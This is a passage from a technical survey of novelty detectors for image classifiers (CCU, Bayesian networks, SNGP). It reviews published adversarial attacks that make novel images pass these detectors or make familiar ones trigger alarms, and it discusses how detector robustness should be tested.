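| Normal training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Performance far from the data and performance near it are nearly unrelated. Outlier exposure helps with novel images but not with far noise, while the Gaussian mixture catches all the far noise but misses many novel images. PreLoad and the linear extra class do about equally well on novel images, so the quadratic logit adds protection only far from the data. Training on outliers, in this case 300,000 unrelated images, improves performance near the data.

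The 20% for the linear extra class is an average over five training runs, with an error bar of 20 percentage points, which is what would result if one run missed all the far noise and the other four missed none. Whether an ordinary extra class protects against distant inputs thus seems to depend on chance in training. Fine-tuning a network on its energy score did worse, missing all the far noise on four of the five data sets. Rashid and colleagues leave training PreLoad on adversarial examples to future work.

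### A density model beside the classifier

The classifier can also be left to extrapolate as it likes if something else decides how much its answer counts. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, train two density models alongside it. One estimates p(x|in), the density of familiar inputs, and the other p(x|out), the density of a broad collection of unrelated images. With K classes, the probability of class k becomes

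p(k|x) = [p_k(x)·p(x|in) + (λ/K)·p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ·p(x|out)],

where p_k(x) is the classifier's softmax probability and λ is the prior odds that an input is an outlier. This is a weighted average of the softmax output and the uniform value 1/K. Meinke and Hein call the method CCU (certified certain uncertainty).

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Far from the data, the familiar density therefore approaches zero much faster than the outlier density, and the overall confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. For example, suppose a familiar Gaussian of width 1 and an outlier Gaussian of width 2 share a center in one dimension. At distance r from the center, the familiar density is 2·exp(−3r²/8) times the outlier density. With ten classes and λ = 1, a softmax confidence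 of 100% at r = 4 becomes an overall confidence of 10.4%.

The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which the predicted class probabilities are nearly uniform, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only in the limit. Meinke and Hein chose simple Gaussians for this reason, since more powerful density models offer no direct control over their values far from the data.

The same formula bounds confidence over a ball of inputs. Within radius R of x₀, the familiar density is at most its value if x₀ were R closer to every familiar Gaussian, and the outlier density is at least its value if x₀ were R further from every outlier Gaussian. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball in which a ten-class CCU network can't exceed 11% confidence. They then attacked CCU and nine other methods within these balls, using 500 gradient steps from each of 50 random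 starts. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Uniform noise | Noise altered within the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| ACET | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CCU could not fail this test, because the attacks were limited to the balls its proof covers. The results for the other methods are informative because Meinke and Hein checked that the balls contained no training or test images. The attack turned Mahalanobis distance's perfect ranking into a perfectly inverted one without coming near a real photograph. ACET also resisted most of the attacks, but it has no guarantee, and the attack succeeded on 3% of the noise images for SVHN and 3.5% for CIFAR-100.

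CCU needs a collection of outliers, and its test error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the normal network. It also has little effect near the training data, where the familiar density dominates, so the formula returns roughly the classifier's softmax confidence.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over settings of its weights and averages their predictions, whereas an ordinary network uses a single setting. Settings that agree on the training data may disagree far from it, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence.

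Kristiadi and colleagues worked out how much it lowers confidence in the far field for two classes. With two classes a single logit is enough, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns it into a probability. Suppose that the weights w of the last layer follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit w·φ(x) is then Gaussian too, with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The averaged probability is approximately

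σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

In the last linear region along a ray, the features are φ(αx) = αu + c for some fixed vectors u and c. For large α the mean logit is therefore about α(μ·u), and the variance is about α²(uᵀΣu). The standard deviation, its square root, grows in proportion to α just as the mean does. The 1 under the root becomes negligible, α cancels, and confidence tends to

σ(|μ·u| / √((π/8)·uᵀΣu)).

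This limit is below 1 as long as the weights are uncertain in the direction u. Kristiadi and colleagues prove upper bounds on the limit for this case and for Gaussian uncertainty in all layers.

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. If the mean logit is 2α and its standard deviation is α, the limit is 96%. Halving the standard deviation raises it to 99.8%. In one experiment on all ten MNIST digits, the last-layer method gave noise scaled by 2,000 an average confidence of 99.9%, and the AUROC was 0.096. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave such noise an average confidence of 17.4% and separated it perfectly. The theory covers only two classes, where results were more consistent. For noise scaled by 100, the AUROC was at least 0.93 on all four two-class data sets, compared with about 0.5 or less for normal training.

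Kristiadi and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around the weights of an already trained network and derives its covariance from the curvature of the loss. This needs no retraining and doesn't move the boundary between two classes. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with their method and 1.2 seconds without it, while Laplace approximations covering all layers took 100 seconds or more. Assuming a larger prior variance for the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

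To drive confidence all the way down to uniform, the variance must grow faster than α². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a random function with mean zero to each logit. They build it from infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks are evenly spaced from the origin outwards. In one dimension, a unit with its kink at c contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)² once x has passed c, and nothing before. Summing over all the kinks between 0 and x gives

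∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3.

The standard deviation now grows like α^1.5, while the mean still grows like α. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore shrinks like 1/√α, and confidence falls to 1/2 with two classes, or 1/K with K classes. The proof relies on the approximation above and on treating the network as linear in its weights. The table shows the confidence for a mean logit of 2α with zero variance, with variance α², and with variance α² + α³/3.

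| Scale α | Single weight setting | Bayesian | Bayesian with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.959 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.633 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.514 |

The extension barely changes confidence near the origin, where the training data lie. That preserves accuracy on familiar inputs, but the basic version also barely lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs nearby. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added the same kind of random function to the network's inner layers. With the extra variance tuned on synthetic noise, this addition lowered the miss rate on ordinary novel images from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. The tuning made calibration on familiar data slightly worse.

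### Distance-aware networks and ensembles

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a classifier distance-aware if its uncertainty increases with an input's distance from the training data. A classifier with an ordinary output layer isn't distance-aware, because its logits reflect distance from the boundaries between classes. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), replaces that layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises as an input's features move away from those of the training data.

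This helps only if inputs unlike the training data also have features unlike those of the training data. A network can map very different inputs to nearly the same features, which is called feature collapse. SNGP counters this in residual networks, where each block outputs x + g(x), by limiting how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by at most a factor a < 1, then B blocks multiply the distance between two inputs by a number between (1 − a)^B and (1 + a)^B. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, that range is about 0.001 to 58, so very different inputs can still end up with nearly the same features. The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, whereas real networks usually reduce the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving distances strictly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable.

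SNGP therefore has to be tested empirically, and recent results depend on how different the novel inputs are from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026) applies it to X-ray diffraction images. At the chosen threshold, an ordinary convolutional network accepted every image of pure noise or of a material outside its classes, while the SNGP networks accepted none. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP networks trained on one image collection reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 against unrelated collections. But networks trained on images of amyloid plaques scored below 0.5 when the novel images were plaques from a different data set. Detecting a change of data source is a common reason for wanting a detector, although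 one can object that these images weren't novel because they had the same class labels.

SNGP is usually compared with deep ensembles, which train the same architecture several times from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, concludes that SNGP detects novel inputs as well as deep ensembles do, with little more computation than a single network. It adds that SNGP doesn't capture the uncertainty between separate solutions that fit the training data, which an ensemble samples directly. That uncertainty doesn't necessarily increase with distance from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble never compares an input with the training data, so its designer has to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

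Making each member of an ensemble Bayesian helps somewhat. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), ensembles of Bayesian networks detected novel inputs better than ordinary ensembles did. But with 10 or 20 members, they made worse predictions on familiar data. The best Bayesian approximation also varied with the data set and the model.

### From low confidence at infinity to a safe detector

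Without several further premises, low confidence at infinity does not imply that a gate relying on that confidence is safe.

The limit must be below the gate's threshold. PreLoad, CCU and the infinite-feature extension meet this condition under their assumptions, because they lower confidence in the ordinary classes to 1/K or less. The basic Bayesian result does not meet it, as the 99.9% confidence on MNIST shows.

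A guarantee about confidence far from the training data also matters only if real inputs can get far enough away. Two valid colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are never more than √3072, or about 55, apart in Euclidean distance. A proof about what happens as α goes to infinity doesn't bound the confidence on these images. CCU's explicit distances and balls can apply to them, but a designer has to compute those for each network. A far-field guarantee is most useful where inputs have no natural maximum, as with the date in Hoffmann and Klein's model of Alzheimer's disease.

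Another premise is that the inputs on which the model fails are far from the training data. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, on a learned policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were accurate on corrupted observations, but delayed observations remained hard to detect. A delayed observation may be dangerous only because it arrives at the wrong time, so it needn't be far from the training data.

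Finally, the attacker must be unable to move a harmful input close to the data or into another region where confidence is high. Far-field guarantees stop an attacker who simply multiplies an input by 10,000. The attacker then has to search for inputs that get through, but such a search often succeeds. Outlier exposure ranked noise almost perfectly, but after gradient steps within the valid range, it ranked the altered noise as more familiar than every photograph. CCU prevents this inside its certified balls, but an attacker can go outside them. Even ACET fails close to the data. Its AUROC for separating altered CIFAR-10 test images from the originals was 0.512, and for CIFAR-100 the figure was 0.267.

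## Making anomalous inputs pass as familiar

Guarantees about inputs far from the training data don't stop an attacker from searching closer in for novel inputs that the detector accepts. This search is an optimisation problem. With s, τ and ε again standing for the novelty score, the threshold and the perturbation budget, the attacker takes a novel input x and looks for the change δ that

minimises s(x + δ), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and x + δ is a valid image.

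The attacker doesn't need the true minimum, because any change that brings the score down to τ is enough.

### Following the gradient

Most published attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which has five steps:

1. Add a small random change to the novel image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the novelty score, which gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.
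3. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Move any pixel that is now outside the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that began at 100 and has reached 110 goes back to 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they all push the score the same way. If gᵢ is the score's gradient with respect to pixel value i, changing each value by at most ε can lower the score by about ε·Σ|gᵢ|. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so if all the gradients have the same size g, the attack lowers the score by about 3,072·ε·g. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √3072·ε·g, or about 55·ε·g.

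The function an attacker minimises depends on the detector. To fool a detector that uses softmax confidence, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, 2020) minimise the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is lowest when any one class has all the probability. In their example, a slightly altered picture of a mailbox passes the detector, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign.

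A search can fail to find changes that would work, so the miss rates in these experiments are lower bounds on the miss rate that the best possible attack would achieve.

### Attacks on the label

The better-known attack on a classifier instead starts from a familiar image and maximises the classification loss for the correct label, so that the classifier predicts the wrong class. The search does not use the novelty score, so any change in that score is a side effect.

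Suppose a network reduces each image to one number, with familiar images of class A near −2 and those of class B near 2. It labels positive numbers as B, and its confidence grows with distance from zero. An attack that alters a class A image to keep raising the probability of B might move it from −2 to 5. Confidence is then higher than for almost any ordinary image, so a softmax detector accepts it. A detector that flags anything more than 2.5 from both centres catches it, because 5 is 3 away from the nearer centre. If the attacker also penalises that distance in the objective, the image ends up near 2, where the label is wrong, the confidence is high and the distance is close to zero.

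In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) perturbed images to change the labels assigned by 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then checked whether novelty scores separated the attacked images from the originals. Mahalanobis distance looked better as the attack on the labels grew stronger. Its AUROC rose from 0.72 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 0.88 at 8/255, while that of softmax confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.02.

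Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, criticise earlier work for testing detectors with attacks on the classifier instead of the detector. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, show how much the choice of target affects the results. Their detector combines three signals from a trained classifier: the energy score, how close the prediction is to changing, and how much it changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Across ten attacks that did not target the detector, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than each of 15 other detectors on all four networks tested.

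Gursoy and Mansard then attacked TriScore directly. They perturbed 2,000 familiar images per network in 40 steps, with a budget of 4/255, by combining the gradient that raises the classification loss with the gradient that lowers the novelty score. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

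| Network | Attack on the label alone | Best attack on label and score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked safest when the attack targeted only the label, but it was the easiest to defeat. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account.

These images were familiar ones with altered labels, so the attacker had to balance changing the label against controlling the novelty score. When the attack put most of its weight on the novelty score, its success rate fell to between 15% and 24%. An attacker who starts from a novel input and doesn't care which label it gets can use the whole budget on the score.

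### Changes of one brightness level

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) was an early test of attacks that alter novel images to make them pass as familiar. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, up to 47.5% of the altered images passed a detector based on a classifier trained to give calibrated confidence. The altered images also evaded ODIN, a detector that computes softmax confidence at a high temperature after slightly adjusting the input. Both detectors rely on novel inputs getting low confidence, and the attack raises that confidence.

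Chen and colleagues showed that the changes can be as small as 1/255 per pixel, a single brightness level, using an attack of ten steps. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of novel images. The miss rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | Misses before | Misses after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
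| Softmax confidence | 51.7% | 99.98% | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| ODIN | 25.8% | 93.5% | 0.939 | 0.285 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.0% | 89.8% | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.5% | 99.99% | 0.985 | 0.251 |

Outlier exposure was by far the best of the four before the attack, but it missed almost every anomalous input afterward. The figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of evasion alone, because Chen and colleagues also altered the familiar images to look novel. Accepting 95% of these altered images requires a looser threshold than accepting 95% of ordinary ones.

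The damage also depends on the data. For networks trained on traffic signs, the same attack raised outlier exposure's miss rate only from 0.02% to 25.9%, and its AUROC was still 0.961. The miss rate of softmax confidence rose from 1.1% to 97.6%.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether larger, better-trained models do better. The task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, which is hard because the two collections look alike and differ only in which objects they show. A large vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.980, compared with about 0.96 for people. Fort altered 128 novel images and no familiar ones, so the attack results measure evasion alone.

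| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after a change of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector built on it compares an image's best match among the familiar class names with its best match among the novel ones. This detector needs no training on the familiar images, but it was the easiest to fool.

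Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar images, held up best. Averaging the scores of two networks helped further. Under attack, the pair reached 0.786 with relative Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for the individual networks. But the advantage of the relative distance mostly disappeared when the novel images were house numbers, which are much easier to tell from CIFAR-100 photographs. Both methods detected unaltered house numbers almost perfectly, but the attack lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.345 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.972 to 0.432 for the relative version.

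Image resolution made the largest difference. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the small originals before attacking them, which gave the attack 442,368 values to change. When the attack could change only the 3,072 values of the original image, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.980 to 0.931. This fits the calculation above, in which the advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of values. A designer could get some of this protection by shrinking every image before scoring it, but that discards detail the detector may need. Fort used only one attack with 30 steps, so a more thorough search might do better against any of these scores.

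Detectors differ less when the attack has a larger budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to attack both standard detectors and detectors built to resist attack. They consider this change too small to alter how the images look, but it made almost all the earlier methods do worse than random guessing.

### Rotated, shifted and blurred inputs

Limiting how much each pixel may change is only one way to define which changes an attacker may make. A rotated photograph of a novel object still shows a novel object, even though nearly every pixel has a different value. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes searches through families of such changes for the novel images that each detector rates as most familiar. One family is affine changes, such as rotating, shifting or scaling the image.

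All ten strong detectors in the study did notably worse under more than one kind of change. Detectors trained to withstand small changes to each pixel, including ACET and CEDA from the previous section, were significantly vulnerable to affine changes. Some detectors also accepted images of a certain colour as familiar. Several density models and autoencoders are known to handle very blurred or nearly uniform images poorly, and the search found such images without prior information about this weakness.

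The study matters for gates because an attacker can make this kind of change by turning a camera or repositioning an object, without access to individual pixels. Robustness to perturbations within a pixel budget doesn't guarantee robustness to these changes.

### Unrecognisable images

An attacker doesn't need to limit the size of the alterations if nobody will compare the altered input with an original. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search to produce "fooling images", which people couldn't recognise but a trained network classified with high confidence. Such a search makes random alterations and keeps the ones that raise the confidence, so it needs the network's output but not its gradients. The results showed that a network can be confident about an input that doesn't resemble its training data in any way a person would recognise.

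Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tests how novelty detectors respond to such images. His attack reverses the usual constraint on distance. It starts from a familiar, correctly classified image x and searches for an image x′ at least ε away that the network gives the same label. Each step lowers the classification loss, and if the image comes too close to x, the attack pushes it back out to the minimum distance. As the distance grows, the object disappears into coloured noise, but the network still assigns the original label with nearly 100% confidence.

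The main experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on ordinary images. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged 0% of the attacked images at every distance tested, while Mahalanobis distance flagged 100%. On ordinary images of house numbers, Mahalanobis distance flagged 70% and softmax confidence flagged 53%.

Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective:

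minimise L(f(x′), y) + λ·d(x′),

where L is the classification loss for the original label y, and d is the Mahalanobis distance. The image still had to stay about 12 units from the original in Euclidean distance. With λ = 0, the detector flagged every image. With λ = 0.001, it flagged none, and every image kept its label. This hardly depended on tuning, since up to λ = 0.02 at least 99% of the images kept their label and the detector still flagged none. Only larger weights interfered with the label, which survived in 77% of images at λ = 0.05 and in 16% at λ = 0.1.

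Other versions of the detector did no better. Borji tried one covariance matrix for all classes and one for each class, in two layers, and a suitable attack reduced detection to 0% in every case. A detector based on the angle to the nearest training images flagged none of the images from the original attack. Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50% of those images when a small vision transformer replaced the ResNet-18, so its initial success depended partly on the architecture.

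The evidence that people can't recognise the images is weaker. Five participants made 260 usable judgements. They recognised 85% of the unaltered images, 9% at a distance of 12 and 8% at a distance of 16, but the last figure comes from 12 judgements and has a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 25%. The participants saw images from the original attack, not those optimised against the Mahalanobis detector, which may be easier or harder to recognise at the same distance. Results from independent models support the general finding. CLIP, for example, classified 24% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at the largest distance, when random guessing would give 10%.

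At a distance of 1, participants still recognised 88% of the attacked images, but Mahalanobis distance already flagged all of them. It therefore detected the attack's effect on the network's features, whether or not a person could still recognise the image. Borji repeated the original attack on a larger network, ResNet-152, and found similar detection rates, but tested only ten of the thousand ImageNet classes.

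### Testing against an attacker who knows

Borji's result follows a pattern that Carlini and Wagner found in ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). These detectors were meant to recognise adversarial examples rather than novel inputs in general, but some used a novelty score, such as how densely familiar images surround an input in feature space. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three attackers. The first doesn't know that the detector exists, the second knows its type and how its designers trained it, and the third knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third attacker defeated all ten detectors.

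One detector was a second neural network trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. It was 98% accurate on MNIST digits against the first attacker. The fully informed attacker got past it every time, and the average Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Another detector looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. It worked on MNIST because of a quirk of the data set: the border pixels of the digits are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10 the detector found no difference between attacked and ordinary images, and on MNIST an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid changing the components it relied on.

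The hardest detector to evade used dropout to randomise the network and flagged inputs on which the network's predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The uncertainty measure varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to work well on it. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would misclassify in the same way. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the images. On MNIST the changes measured 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 they were five times larger than without the detector but still invisible.

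An adaptive attack may thus fail only because the attacker chose a poor objective. A detector can also be hard to attack because one of its parts, such as image compression, has no useful gradient. Attackers get around this by running the real operation in the forward pass and computing the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. Gursoy and Mansard used a similar shortcut for a part of TriScore whose exact gradient would have required second derivatives.

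Evading a detector can, however, make an attack less effective at changing labels. Kalita and Singh tested a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same under small changes such as rotation, blur and noise. With a budget of 4/255, an attack aimed only at the classifier changed 98% of the labels. When the attack put a heavy weight on stability, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the labels changed. With a lighter weight, 70% of the labels changed and the AUROC was 0.67. The attacker could fool the classifier or the detector but seldom both. Kalita and Singh tried only one adaptive objective and don't claim that the detector is robust, which is sensible given what happened with dropout. The trade-off also helps only when the attacker wants to change the label of a familiar image.

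Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers show that an informed attacker fails even with a strong iterative attack, and report the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, such as 1%. High detection rates against attacks that ignore the detector don't meet that standard, because they measure how well it recognises the traces of particular attacks and leave its resistance to evasion untested.

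### What the attacker needs to know

The attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Fort assume full access to the network. Attackers without it can exploit transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the usual methods. The attacker trains a substitute model on the same or similar data, attacks the substitute and sends the result to the real target. Attacking several substitutes at once makes transfer more likely. An attacker who can query the target can choose queries that locate its decision boundary and train the substitute on the answers. The attacker can also use queries to search directly for an input that fools the target, without gradients.

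Querying a novelty detector is risky for an attacker if the detector alerts a human every time it flags an input. The attacker can avoid alerts while developing the input by testing it on a substitute model, and send only the finished version to the real detector.

Carlini and Wagner measured how well attacks transfer between models by giving half the training data to the defender and the other half to the attacker. Attacks built on the attacker's model fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, whether or not the defender had added a detector. Against the detector based on feature density, the attacker succeeded with only 5% of the training data.

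Evasion transfers especially well between detectors that use the same classifier. Gursoy and Mansard optimised images against TriScore alone, and at least 99% of them also evaded softmax confidence, the energy score and three other detectors on the same network. Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on data that the attack had not used, and it flagged none of the attack images either. His attacker had to know the classifier and the type of detector, but not the detector's parameters. Keeping those parameters secret therefore gives little protection if the system uses a publicly available network, as many do.

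Fooling a different classifier with the same images is harder, at least for Borji's images. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 gave the intended label to half of the images made for the ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 did so for 23% of those made for the VGG-11. For ImageNet networks the share was 10%, and it fell to zero as the images moved further from the originals. This poor transfer is not a reliable defense against attacks with small budgets. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports on a related task, distinguishing real photographs from images made by diffusion models. Attackers who knew neither the target detector's method nor its training data reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the level of chance.

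### Disagreement over what robustness means

Many novelty detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Researchers disagree about what such a detector should do with an image that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. Chen and colleagues count the image as familiar and want the detector to let it through, because a stop sign with invisible changes is still a stop sign. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) want the detector to flag it, because the classifier is about to get it wrong.

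Chen and colleagues support their view with an experiment in which detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked to change their predicted label. This is weak evidence that the images are familiar, because such attacks raise confidence, and detectors based on confidence would accept the images whether or not they were familiar. The argument based on what the images show is stronger.

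Lorenz and colleagues partly accept that argument. They also define such images as altered versions of familiar ones, not as members of a different distribution. They add that the network attends to different parts of the image after the attack. But in their benchmark, they count it as a miss when a detector accepts one of these images. All 16 post-hoc detectors they tested performed inadequately by that standard, and only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, detected some of the attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

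For a safety gate, the disagreement is about which component has to prevent the error. A car that reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit is dangerous under either definition. If the designer treats the sign as familiar, either the classifier has to withstand the change or another safeguard has to catch it.

The second dispute is about adaptive attacks. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong attacks on the classifier, the second uses larger data sets and more kinds of network, the third includes a strategy for countering the attack, and the fourth uses adaptive attacks and novel inputs altered to look familiar. They ask designers of every new detector to complete at least the first level, but don't regard withstanding adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for novelty detectors. There is a case for this, since most of these detectors are meant for natural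 changes in the data, the standard benchmarks include no attacks, and a shared set of attacked images would be easy to add.

Results at the first level can mislead, though. On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance separated PGD-attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.9995, while the energy score's AUROC was 0.001. Against DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that alters the label, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.49, no better than chance. Neither attack took the detector into account. Under Carlini and Wagner's ordering of attackers, a detector that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against one who does. A first-level test can therefore rule a detector out but can't establish that it is safe to rely on, as the fall from 100% to 0% in Borji's results shows.

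## Making familiar inputs trigger alarms

An attacker can also do the reverse, altering a harmless, familiar input until the detector flags it. Chen and colleagues call this an inlier attack and believed they were the first to study it. In their example, small changes to a stop sign make the detector reject it, so the car never acts on the sign.

The attacker keeps the same limits as before and reverses only the sign of the optimisation, looking for the change δ that maximises the novelty score s(x + δ). They can stop once the score passes the threshold τ. To attack detectors that use softmax confidence, Chen and colleagues reuse the PGD loop from their evasion attack but push all the class probabilities towards 1/K.

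In the previous section's one-number example, familiar images of class A lie near −2, those of class B lie near 2, and confidence grows with distance from zero. To trigger a softmax detector, the attacker moves a class A image from −2 towards 0. That doesn't work against the detector that flags anything more than 2.5 from both centres, because 0 is only 2 away from each. The attacker has to move the image outwards instead, for example to −4.6, where the classifier still correctly labels it A.

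Causing a false alarm often requires access to somebody else's input, such as a road sign or another user's request, whereas an attacker trying to evade a detector usually alters their own input.

### How easily image detectors raise false alarms

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked familiar and novel images separately, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ATOM's designers hardened it only against altered novel images.

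| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Novel images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best detector without an attack but the easiest to trigger. A likely reason is that familiar images form compact clusters in feature space, so a familiar image can leave its cluster in almost any direction, while a novel image has to move towards a particular cluster. Softmax confidence was easier to evade than to trigger. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) reports the same pattern for a CLIP model scored by the entropy of its predictions. The detector's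 AUROC fell from 0.899 to 0.474 when the attack altered familiar images, and to 0.138 when it altered novel ones.

ATOM was trained to resist attacks that alter novel images, but not attacks that alter familiar ones. The effect is clearest on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 0.728 when novel images were altered and 0.089 when familiar images were. Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate the cause with a two-dimensional example. Training on altered novel points pulled the boundary tightly around the familiar points, so a smaller change was enough to move a familiar point across it. They trained their own detector, ATD, against both attacks, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.837 when familiar images were altered.

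Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report even better results in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that many detectors raise needless alarms by treating altered familiar images as novel. Their method, SaGD, trains on altered familiar images and needs no collection of novel ones. Such training tends to end in sharp minima, where a small change to the network's weights raises the loss steeply, so SaGD steers it towards flatter ones. The novelty score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

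Li and colleagues altered both familiar and novel images, again by up to 8/255, and averaged the results over five attacks and one test without an attack. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, SaGD missed 27.7% of novel images, compared with 42.6% for ATD and 56.1% for ATOM. When only familiar images were under attack, SaGD's AUROC was 0.957 and ATD's was 0.887.

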